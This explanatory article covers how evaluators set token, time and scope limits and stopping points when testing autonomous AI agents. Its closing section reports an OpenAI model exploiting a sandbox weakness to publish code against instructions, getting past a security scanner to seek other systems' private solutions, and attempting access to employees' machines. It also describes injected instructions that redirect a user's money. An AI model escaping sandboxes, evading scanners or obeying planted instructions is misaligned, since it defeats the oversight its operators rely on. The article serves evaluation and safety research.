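# Limiting the length, scope and escalation of tests of autonomous AI agents

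## What is limited in a test of an AI agent, and why

An AI agent consists of a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal, and the software that runs it. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an agent opens files, runs programs, searches the web or sends messages, and uses the result of each action to choose the next, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups test agents to learn what they can do and whether they cause harm in the process. Because no test can run indefinitely or give the agent access to everything, the evaluators who design it decide in advance when it stops, what the agent can access and how far they will let a harmful act go. OpenAI's experience in 2026 with a model that works for long stretches made these decisions urgent.

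*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses the word "agent" more narrowly, to mean the model and the method that turns its output into actions. It calls the surrounding software the harness, and finds that the harness often determines how long a task the system can finish. An evaluator has to run the model and harness together, so a test result applies to the combination and may change when either part does.

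### One run, from instruction to stop

A run is one attempt by an agent in a test. For example, the test may be a capture-the-flag puzzle, a standard computer security exercise in which the solver must find a secret string hidden in a system. The evaluator starts the test environment, here a sandbox, which is a sealed-off computer that holds the puzzle and little else. The first instruction states the task and lists the agent's tools, such as a command line and a way to submit answers. The agent lists the files and finds a locked archive. It writes a script to try likely passwords, gets an error message, corrects the script, opens the archive and submits the string inside. The run ends when an automatic check confirms the answer. The transcript is the record of every instruction, action and result in the run.

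Each call to the model in such a run is a turn. One turn often produces several messages, because tool output also counts as a message. Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the report of a joint exercise by government testing bodies, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 28 messages in successful runs on puzzles of this kind and 133 in failed ones.

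Evaluators usually measure the computing that a run consumes in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes; a token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Evaluators count tokens differently, so two tests with the same token limit can allow quite different amounts of work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), counts everything the tested model takes in and puts out, including the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test of whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products, gives each run 5 million tokens, but counts each output token as two fresh input tokens and each token of input that the system has already stored as a tenth of one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how agents spend large budgets,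 counts stored input in full.

### Length, scope and escalation

The run limit is the point at which the evaluator stops a run. UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a page in the manual for its testing software Inspect, describes limits on elapsed time, working time (which excludes waiting for a busy server), messages, turns, tokens and money. The first reason it gives for setting a limit is that agents get stuck on tasks they have no realistic prospect of completing, and occasionally issue a command that never finishes.

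Cost also limits tests. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, introducing their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, mention that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each to evaluate on a benchmark called ExploitBench, not including engineers' time. Longer runs also leave less money for testing agents on more problems. *When Agents Slow Down* sets a target of 100 million tokens for every run, and at that length its computing budget covered only fourteen problems.

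Evaluators also want to compare models, and a comparison means little if one model had ten times as long as another. McFadyen and colleagues recommend matched budgets over a wide range for this reason. Limits also help evaluators finish testing before a model is released. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements published by the non-profit METR, describes about 1,000 runs for a single model, six on each task, all under a token and time limit. The runs take a day in theory, but with broken infrastructure, repairs to tasks and human review of suspicious runs, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. If the runs themselves lasted days, the result might well arrive after the model had shipped.

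Scope is the set of tools, networks, accounts, targets, people and other agents that an agent can reach in a test. In *Agent in a Bottle*, each agent gets one graphics processor, ten hours and internet access through a proxy, an intermediate server that lets the researchers control and record what the agent uses online. An agent may call its own underlying model for help, but no other model. This limit keeps scores comparable, since later models could otherwise score better merely because they had more models to borrow from.

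More often, the limit protects people outside the test. Every tool in the fraud and data-leakage half of the joint exercise was a simulation that imitated an action without performing it. Seah and colleagues concede that this made the test somewhat less realistic, but defend it as a way to avoid unforeseen effects on the real world. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note that investigators then had to use other agents to search the records for harmful actions, and that the investigators acknowledged the limits and biases of this method.

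The last limit is on how far a harmful course of action may go. An escalation pathway here is a sequence of increasingly serious actions open to the agent. Some tasks in the joint exercise ask the agent to do something harmless, such as reading a file, and plant an instruction in the file to send the user's money to a stranger. The pathway might run from looking up the account, through preparing the transfer, to sending it. An evaluator can halt the run at any of these steps. Halting early is clearly justified when the accounts are real, because a completed transfer would harm someone. If they are simulated, the agent can go to the end without harming anyone, and the evaluator learns whether it would have stopped on its own. Seah and colleagues record partial and complete execution of a harmful act separately, although both count as a fail.

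"Escalation pathway" also means a channel through which the agent can refer a problem to a human. That channel is part of the scope. In some tasks of the joint exercise, the instructions are ambiguous, for instance because two recipients share a name, and asking the user which one to write to counts as safe behaviour. If nobody can answer during a test, the agent loses that option and may look more reckless than it would be in use.

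### Runs that end and runs that hit the limit

A run ends by itself when the agent completes the task or gives up. It is truncated if a limit stops it before the task or the behaviour of interest finishes. Inspect scores a run that hits its limit like any other, and according to UK AISI the score is nearly always "incorrect", the same as for a wrong answer. Inspect also logs how many turns and tokens each run used, so evaluators can check the logs to tell truncated runs from wrong answers.

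It is worth checking how often failed runs hit the token limit, because models differ a great deal. In the cybersecurity half of the joint exercise, two unnamed models attempted a set of puzzles called Cybench with 2.5 million tokens per run. Model E hit the limit in about 81 per cent of its failed runs. Model F did so in 19 per cent, and usually called a tool for giving up long before that point. When Seah and colleagues doubled the limit to 5 million, Model E's success rate hardly changed. The transcripts suggest that this was because it was repeating itself. In 55 per cent of all Model E's runs, consecutive passages of reasoning were nearly identical. In one of these runs, the agent said at turn 71 that it was giving up, then said so again in the same words at turn 72.

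So an agent whose run is truncated was not always about to succeed. On other benchmarks it may have been, since McFadyen and colleagues found scores on several of them still rising well beyond the usual budgets. An evaluator cannot tell from a single truncated run which is the case.

Whether a run ends by itself also depends partly on the evaluator, whose rules can largely prevent an agent from giving up. In *When Agents Slow Down*, if an agent exits before using its 100 million tokens, the researchers resume the same session from where it left off. In one of their conditions, McFadyen and colleagues never tell the model whether its answer is right. They keep inviting it to refine the answer or try something else until the tokens run out or a second model judges that it is repeating itself.

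A test run cut short by a limit produces what statisticians call a censored observation. If a laboratory burns light bulbs for 1,000 hours and some are still lit at the end, it knows only that those bulbs last at least 1,000 hours. It would be wrong to record them as never failing, and also wrong to leave them out, because they are the longest-lasting bulbs and omitting them would make the average life look too short. Similarly, when a run is cut short, the evaluator knows that an event had not happened by the limit, but not whether it would have happened later. The event may be welcome, such as solving the puzzle, or unwelcome, such as logging in with somebody else's password. If the agent finishes its job before the limit and does nothing wrong, the evaluator has seen the whole job.

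### Ability and inclination

The usefulness of a truncated run depends on the purpose of the test. A capability test measures what an agent can do when it tries, while a propensity test measures what it is inclined to do when nobody asks for the harmful act. The puzzles in the joint exercise test capability. One of its leakage tasks comes close to a pure propensity test. The user asks the agent to post some messages from a file, one of which contains a password, and the evaluator watches whether the agent leaks it without being asked to. A third kind of task, in which the user openly asks for something criminal such as finding a fake passport, tests whether the agent refuses rather than what it does unprompted.

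A capability test that is cut short gives a lower bound on what the agent can do, because the agent might have solved more with more time. McFadyen and colleagues compare a tight budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. On a set of medical questions, however, their models sometimes reached a good answer and then made it worse, so a longer run can score below a shorter one if only the final answer is marked. The lower bound applies to what the agent can reach, which is normally what matters when the ability being tested is dangerous.

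In a propensity test, the number of harmful acts observed is also a minimum, but a safety claim needs a maximum, so a count of zero does not show that the agent is safe. If an agent behaves well for two hours before the limit stops it, the transcript is equally consistent with an agent that never misbehaves and one that would have misbehaved in the third hour. The evaluator can say only that no harmful act was observed before the limit. Any further conclusion requires an assumption about the hazard, which is the chance that a harmful act happens in the next short interval, given that none has happened yet. Two hours without a harmful act do not show whether the hazard stays level afterwards or rises.

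An agent can also seem well-inclined only because it lacks the ability to finish a harmful task, such as a fraud. To avoid this mistake, the joint exercise's openly criminal tasks count only an outright refusal as a pass, so a half-finished crime is a fail. Its human annotators could also mark a run as not assessable, for example when a technical fault made it impossible to judge whether the agent would have gone on to act safely or harmfully. The same option would be useful on most score sheets for truncated runs.

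### A model's time horizon and a test's run limit

METR publishes a 50 per cent time horizon for many leading models, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Because it is given in hours, it is easy to mistake for a run limit. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do its tasks, records how long they take, fits a curve that relates each agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses one half. In a note on the limitations of the measure, METR (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range of uncertainty from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stresses that this is the human labour the model can replace, not the time it can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

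A tenfold increase in time horizon is not equally difficult at every point on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new version adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

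A model with a horizon of five hours may finish a task that takes a person five hours in only one, so a run limit of two hours would be ample. The same model may also stay busy for a full day on a queue of small jobs. METR would not call that a day-long task, because it counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon is therefore of little use to an evaluator worried about what an agent does in its twentieth hour, since the agent can reach that hour by doing only short tasks.

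### An agent for 24-hour jobs

Suppose a company wants to let an agent maintain its internal software unattended for 24 hours at a time. An evaluator first has to judge whether the agent will take a step that nobody authorised during such a job, such as using someone else's account. The evaluator can use at most 1,200 agent-hours, where one agent-hour is one agent running for one hour.

Test runs as long as the real job would show how the agent behaves in the later hours, but the budget covers only a few of them. It covers many more short runs, none of which gets near the end of the day. The evaluator must also choose between the company's real systems, where a mistake can harm people, and a copy, which may lack the account the agent would have misused. Someone must decide before the test whether a run should stop if the agent obtains a stranger's password in the fifth hour, or continue so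 that the transcript shows what the agent does with it.

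## Setting time, token and turn limits when testing ability

Before judging whether the maintenance agent will use somebody else's account, an evaluator needs to know whether it could get into one if it tried. A capability test can check this, but if the test stops after two hours, an agent that needs six to find a way in will look harmless. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published measurements of how much such limits affect scores on seven benchmarks. A larger budget raised scores by more than ten percentage points on some benchmarks and by almost nothing on others.

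### How AISI measured the effect

The main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted five benchmarks. TerminalBench has tasks to complete at a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing real software. FrontierMath contains expert-level problems whose answers a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many fields, and HealthBench tests medical advice, which another model marks against physicians' criteria. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests, a suite of 71 capture-the-flag puzzles and The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network.

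A model can read far less text at once than the 5 to 100 million tokens these runs allowed. The software therefore used context compaction, which replaced the earlier part of the run with a summary written by the model whenever the text in front of it passed 130,000 tokens. The agent could also submit up to 999 answers in a run. In the main experiment, every model attempted each task ten times. In five of these runs, it received only an acknowledgement after each answer. In the other five, it was told whether the answer was right, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer.

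For each run, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first gave a correct answer. The cumulative success curve, y(t), is the share of all runs that had succeeded by t tokens. If the agent first answers correctly after 3 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at any limit below 3 million and a success at any limit from there up. One set of long runs therefore shows what the success rate would have been at every shorter limit. METR (2026), in a July note on metrics of model ability, adds that this works only if the agent acts on what has already happened in the run, and not on how much budget it expects to have left.

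To see whether a curve is still rising where the test stops, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope at the cap:

slope = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

The top line is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log10(2) (about 0.301) converts it into a gain per tenfold increase. Suppose 48 per cent of runs have succeeded by 5 million tokens and 51 per cent by the cap of 10 million. The slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. If the curve kept rising at that rate, the success rate at 100 million tokens would be about 61 per cent.

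McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when the slope is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 percentage points. A few runs can change whether growth counts as weak. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs of each, two successes during the last doubling are enough to put the slope above 1. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks in this study, so one such success among 60 runs gives a slope of 5.5. An evaluator who reports a slope should also report the number of runs.

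### Where a larger budget helped

The table shows the gain on the five main benchmarks from raising the usual limit to the study's own. Where published limits vary, the highest is the baseline. The last two columns compare one run that uses the whole budget with ten runs that share it, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | One long run (% solved) | Ten short runs (% solved) |
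|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 50.1 | 78.4 |

SWE-Bench Pro gained only 0.3 because its highest published limit is already 16 million tokens, so nearly doubling it could add little. HealthBench also gained only 0.3, even though its starting limit is tiny and the models were given over 600 times as much. The FrontierMath gain is an average over models with a wide spread of 11 points, and it is based on those 12 tasks.

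AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from July 2026, reports gains that look much larger. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks and by about 22 per cent on maths and academic tasks. The gains look larger partly because they are measured from 1 million tokens, which is near the bottom of the usual range of limits for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, whereas the June gains are measured from the top.

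The July percentages also appear to be relative increases, although AISI does not say so. On FrontierMath, a gain of 11.7 points takes the average from about 51 to 62.5 per cent, a relative increase of 23 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, the whole gain between 64,000 and 5 million tokens was 11.9 points, so the gain between 1 million and 5 million can hardly have been 22 points. If so, the two publications are consistent, and for software tasks 1 million tokens is too few and 10 million is close to enough for most of the models tested.

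The token cap was slightly too low on TerminalBench, where all six models still had a slope above 1 at the cap. The reasons runs stopped also support this. Without feedback, 34 per cent of TerminalBench runs used up their tokens, compared with 8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro and none on HealthBench. Almost all the other runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer. More tokens would not have helped those runs much unless something had made the agent change its approach.

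Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues separate three possible reasons. A newer model may solve tasks that older ones cannot (reach), solve the same tasks more consistently (reliability) or solve them with fewer tokens (efficiency). They count a task as within reach only if at least two runs solve it, which excludes a single lucky success. Reach improved on all six benchmarks they could analyse this way, reliability on five and efficiency on four. On FrontierMath, the curves of the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened early, while those of their successors mostly kept rising. A limit that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's, and keeping it for comparison will hide part of the progress.

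### Feedback, and the choice between long and short runs

Telling the agent whether its answer is right helps most when it has many different answers to try. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16 and 13. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded. On TerminalBench, however, most of the gain came by the fifth submission with feedback, compared with the fourteenth without it.

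Whether to give feedback depends on what the test is meant to represent. Someone breaking into a computer finds out at once whether a password works, so a cybersecurity test that reports success is realistic. A doctor asking a model for advice has no answer key, so if the evaluator supplies one, the score measures what the model can find with a perfect checker that the doctor wouldn't have. Feedback also rewards guessing, so McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

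Testers can use the same number of tokens for one long run or several short ones. Ten short runs did better on average than one long run on all five benchmarks. The gain was under three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 points on HealthBench. Ten runs overtook one at a budget of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, where each attempt amounts to answering a question. On SWE-Bench Pro the budget had to be at least 23 million tokens, because every new run has to read the code and find the fault again before it can make progress. On FrontierMath, the three newest models (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten runs than with one.

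Splitting a token budget into a few runs may work better than using it for one long run or ten short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* proposes finding the point at which continuing a run improves the result more slowly than starting again would. For the model Kimi K2.7 on a shape-packing puzzle, that point came at 38 million tokens. With a budget of 100 million tokens, three runs beat one long run by 264 points and ten short runs by 355 on the Elo scale used in chess, which correspond to winning about 82 and 89 per cent of comparisons. The published rule is to divide the budget by 38 million and round down, which gives two runs rather than three, so the experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. The point also has to be measured for each task, because a curve averaged over similar tasks did not predict it.

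For a dangerous ability, an evaluator should try both arrangements and report the better result, because an attacker can do the same. The score for several runs applies only if somebody can recognise the successful one. This is easy for a break-in, but on HealthBench it took a marking scheme. A patient with ten pieces of advice and no way to rank them could not get the ten-run result in the table.

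### Why a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity puzzles. The number of tokens rises roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. So if 2.5 million tokens are just enough for a one-hour task, a 20-hour task needs about 20 million with an exponent of 0.7 and 50 million with an exponent of 1.

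AISI's own illustration is steeper, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 1 or less would multiply the tokens by at most 60, which is too little to turn thousands into several million. The figures are therefore best taken as rough orders of magnitude. AISI warns that individual tasks scatter widely around the trend, that it has tested only these two fields, and that the relation may shift as models become more efficient.

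A low token limit can hide an agent's ability to complete a long task. In The Last Ones, an agent has to explore a simulated corporate network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and extract data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed the task with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have produced no successes. With larger budgets, AISI recorded 6 successes in 10 attempts for a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

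Shorter tasks can also need large budgets. In March 2026 AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that about 8 per cent of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only after the agent had used between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size required as many additional tokens as the entire budget before it.

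These late successes also change estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI calculates a time horizon for cybersecurity at an 80 per cent success rate, using a method that allows for truncated runs. For the leading models, the horizon rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from the larger budget, which makes the trend about 60 per cent steeper for models released over the past year. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months with 2.5 million tokens per task. A slope 60 per cent steeper would shorten that to about 2.9 months. This is only a rough indication, because the two estimates cover different periods, but if a government planned its defences around the slower figure, its forecast could be off by more than a year after three years.

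### When the tasks are too short

As the budget grows, the agent eventually solves nearly every task in the test. According to an AISI post that METR quotes, success rates on AISI's cybersecurity tasks are so high without the cap of 2.5 million tokens that a time horizon cannot be calculated. If success never falls to 50 or 80 per cent, the horizon lies beyond the longest task, and the evaluator has to guess how success rates change on longer tasks.

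A suite with only a few long tasks cannot measure an agent's success rate on long tasks precisely. Suppose that five tasks in a suite of 228, the size of METR's in early 2026, take a person 16 hours or longer. An agent that solves three of the five has a measured success rate of 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. Running each task six times, as METR does, gives a better estimate for those five tasks but very little information about other long tasks. METR warns against horizon estimates above 16 hours because of this shortage, which the longer tasks in its November update help to ease.

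METR's July note describes an alternative for tasks where results vary in quality rather than being just right or wrong, such as making a program run faster. The evaluator gives the agent and a human expert the same budget and finds the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as the expert. METR calls this the expenditure horizon. The method uses one task and a range of budgets instead of a large collection of long tasks, but it also fails once the agent beats the expert at every budget.

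### Scoring unfinished runs by milestones

When no run finishes a long task, the slope of the completion rate at the cap can't show whether a larger budget would help. With a limit of 20 million tokens, no model would have completed The Last Ones, so the slope between 10 million and 20 million tokens would be zero, just as it would be for a model that had reached its ceiling. Counting the steps each run completed avoids this problem. On that measure, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found steady gains with larger budgets and no plateau.

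A step count cannot be read as a probability, because an agent that completes half the steps may be stuck for good on the next one. Phuong and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 that does yield a probability. The evaluator divides the task into milestones and starts separate runs at each, with the earlier work already done. Multiplying the success rates gives an estimate for the whole task:

P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(milestone 3, given 2) × …

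If an agent passes each of four milestones half the time, its estimated chance of completing the whole task is 1 in 16. Ten runs of the whole task would all fail more often than not, but ten runs from each milestone would almost certainly include at least one success at every stage. Runs from a milestone are also shorter, so they are less likely to hit the limit.

The method's weakness is that it assumes the agent must pass every milestone in the planned order. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested it on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, using 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs from each milestone. When a complete run counted as a success only if it passed every milestone, the method worked well, and the true success rate fell outside its 97.5 per cent interval on only one task. When only the final answer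 counted, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low because the agents had found routes that the milestones left out. The researchers had picked tasks with a natural order, so the error is probably larger on a task like a break-in, which can be done in many ways.

They found a stronger bias in a related method, in which a human expert chooses one of several actions the model proposes at each step. The formula multiplies the estimate by at most one half for every choice, even when the expert takes the model's first suggestion. After five choices, the estimate cannot exceed 1 in 32, however capable the model is.

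In a reanalysis of the 2024 results, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) raises a further problem with starting from prepared states. On a task that involved implementing a research paper, two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones, and Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the task below 1 in 2,700. They calculated that figure by multiplication from 40 failures, and it holds only if the prepared states resemble those the agent would have reached by itself. An agent may well do better with its own half-finished code than with somebody else's. Milestones are a good way to find out where an agent gets stuck, but a very low probability calculated from them is weak evidence that the agent can't complete a dangerous task.

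### Stopping runs early to save money

Long budgets are more practical if hopeless runs stop sooner. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent would succeed. It learns from the records of other agents on the same benchmark and uses signs such as repeated edits that produce the same error. One part estimates the chance of success and another the chance of failure. As soon as either estimate passes a set threshold, the run stops and the prediction becomes the score.

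On three benchmarks, this method saved 13 to 26 per cent of the agents' steps. Its predictions were right for 89 to 97 per cent of the runs it stopped, and an agent's overall score changed by one or two points on average. A lower threshold saves more steps but makes the scores less accurate. On SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-Bench Pro, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 raised the saving from 26 to 63 per cent of steps and the average error from 1.1 to 4.1 points.

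Shi and colleagues' method tended to lower the scores of the strongest agents by more than the average. In one setting on TerminalBench, scores fell by 2.0 points on average across 37 agents, but two of the top three lost 3.6 and 4.6 points. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, the top three all lost more than the average. This is probably because the program learned to recognize failure mostly from weaker agents, and stronger ones more often recover from a bad start. A large budget is meant to reveal those recoveries. The method suits a developer who tests small changes to an agent dozens of times, at 700 dollars or more for each pass through SWE-bench Verified, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether a new model has a dangerous ability.

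Stopping a run as soon as the agent completes the task is unsuitable for propensity tests. In one run that Shi and colleagues describe, the agent fixed the fault at step 23 and continued testing until step 45. Stopping at step 23 would have given the right score for ability in about half the steps, but an evaluator studying the agent's conduct would have lost the second half of the record.

Evaluators can also end the whole test early, once further runs seem unlikely to change their choice of agent. In one setting in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), such a rule cut spending by 16 percentage points of the full budget but lowered the score for the quality of the choice from 0.756 to 0.614. On some other benchmarks, early stopping barely lowered the score, partly because the full test would not have distinguished the agents either.

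### Choosing a limit and reporting the result

An evaluator should begin with only one limit tight enough to stop a working agent. A token limit is usually the best choice, since clock time also depends on how busy the provider's computers are. Turns are a poor substitute for tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 50 turns correspond to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million. Five times as many turns use 34 times as many tokens, presumably because the agent rereads its growing history at every turn. The limits on turns and time should be loose enough to stop only runs that have hung. Otherwise a forgotten timeout may flatten the performance curve, and the evaluator will mistake this for the model's limit.

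Testers should also use the highest-performing version of the model and its software, as METR (2024) recommends in its guidelines on drawing out a model's abilities. METR lists more computing and better handling of long contexts among the ways to improve performance. A large budget is wasted if the agent loses track of its work the first time its context is compacted.

The next step is a sweep, which is a set of runs with a limit well above the expected need, recording the number of tokens used at each success. This may cost less than the high limit suggests. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60, because many runs ended early. At that average, five runs on each of 40 tasks would cost about $2,000.

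From these runs the evaluator can plot the curve, calculate its slope at the cap and count the tasks the model can complete at each budget. AISI is working on a definition of a "minimum informative budget", based on whether more compute still lets a model complete more tasks. Until there is an agreed definition, a reasonable check is to double the limit and see whether the model can complete any new tasks. The result applies only to the model and tasks tested, so the check needs to be repeated for each new model.

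AISI and Irregular describe choosing a limit by the cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the limit is too low for runs to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that fail anyway. The limit with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a company that wants to buy solutions cheaply, but it can be too low for a safety test. Suppose that a run costs 2 dollars at 10 million tokens and 10 in 100 succeed, while at 50 million tokens a run costs 8 dollars and 20 in 100 succeed. The cost per success rises from 20 dollars to 40, but the lower limit misses half of the successes found at the higher one, and 40 dollars would not deter many attackers.

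Along with the curve, evaluators should report whether each run succeeded, gave up, repeated itself, ran out of tokens or time, or hit a technical fault. A flat curve is convincing if few of the failed runs used up their tokens. If most of them did, the evaluator has to check the transcripts for the kind of repetition that Model E showed in the joint exercise. For tasks that no run finished, comparing the number of steps completed at half the limit and at the full limit gives the same kind of evidence.

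The report should show the whole curve of results against budget, with the limits in every unit, the number of runs per task, the number of answers allowed and the feedback the agent received. Few publications do this. Among 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, including research papers, company announcements and leaderboards, 69 per cent gave no token limit, 77 per cent no time limit and 56 per cent no number of runs per task. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the result is a minimum estimate of the agent's ability. For example, the evaluator of the maintenance agent could write that the agent got into another user's account in 4 of 50 runs with up to 50 million tokens, that 3 of the 4 successes came after 25 million tokens, and that a larger budget would probably have produced more.

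## Unsafe behaviour that appears late in a run

Suppose a capability test has shown that the maintenance agent can get into another user's account. The evaluator still has to find out whether the agent would do so unasked during a 24-hour job, and whether a two-hour run would reveal it. The simplest reason a longer run may be riskier is that it gives the agent more opportunities to misuse an account. If the chance of misuse is 1 per cent in any given hour, it is about 2 per cent over two hours and 21 per cent over 24. Because the hourly risk stays constant in this example, the evaluator would learn about as much from twelve two-hour runs as from one 24-hour run.

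Short runs are a poorer substitute for long ones if unsafe behaviour becomes more likely as a run goes on. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists losing track of an earlier decision and drifting from the goal among the failures that single-step tests do not reveal. An agent may also keep trying to get past an obstacle until it succeeds, or pick up bad habits from other agents. It might even deliberately delay unsafe behaviour until it believes the test is over, though that depends on what it knows about the run's limit. The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven, and an evaluator who knows what to look for can produce some of the failures in a short run.

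### An agent that keeps trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

In one incident, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox was supposed to prevent this, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and published the entry. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly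 closed the entry, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it.

A 30-minute test of the same model would have recorded no breach. The transcript would probably have shown the model looking for a way out, so an evaluator who counted attempts as well as successes might have had some warning.

In another incident, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model then found a way past the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concludes that steps that each look acceptable can add up to an outcome nobody would approve. This is a reason to examine whole transcripts, but it is weaker evidence that tests need long runs, because a blocked attempt and a second try can fit into a short test.

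OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also gave users a clearer view of long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. To check the monitor, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

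The account omits how many runs the model made, how long they lasted, how many went wrong and at what point, and how many situations the small set contained. It also mentions no outside check, which matters most for the grading. One of the misses graded as low in severity was a failed attempt to get into other employees' machines without a good reason, which is close to what worries the evaluator of the maintenance agent.

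OpenAI concedes in a footnote that a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices vary at random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without misbehaviour therefore does not prove that the model has improved. The account also does not establish that the length of the run caused the misbehaviour, because OpenAI compares the model with earlier ones that gave up sooner rather than with the same model under a shorter limit. The incidents are good evidence that the existing tests missed real failures, but they do not show how much longer those tests should have been.

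### The same scenarios at four and ten turns

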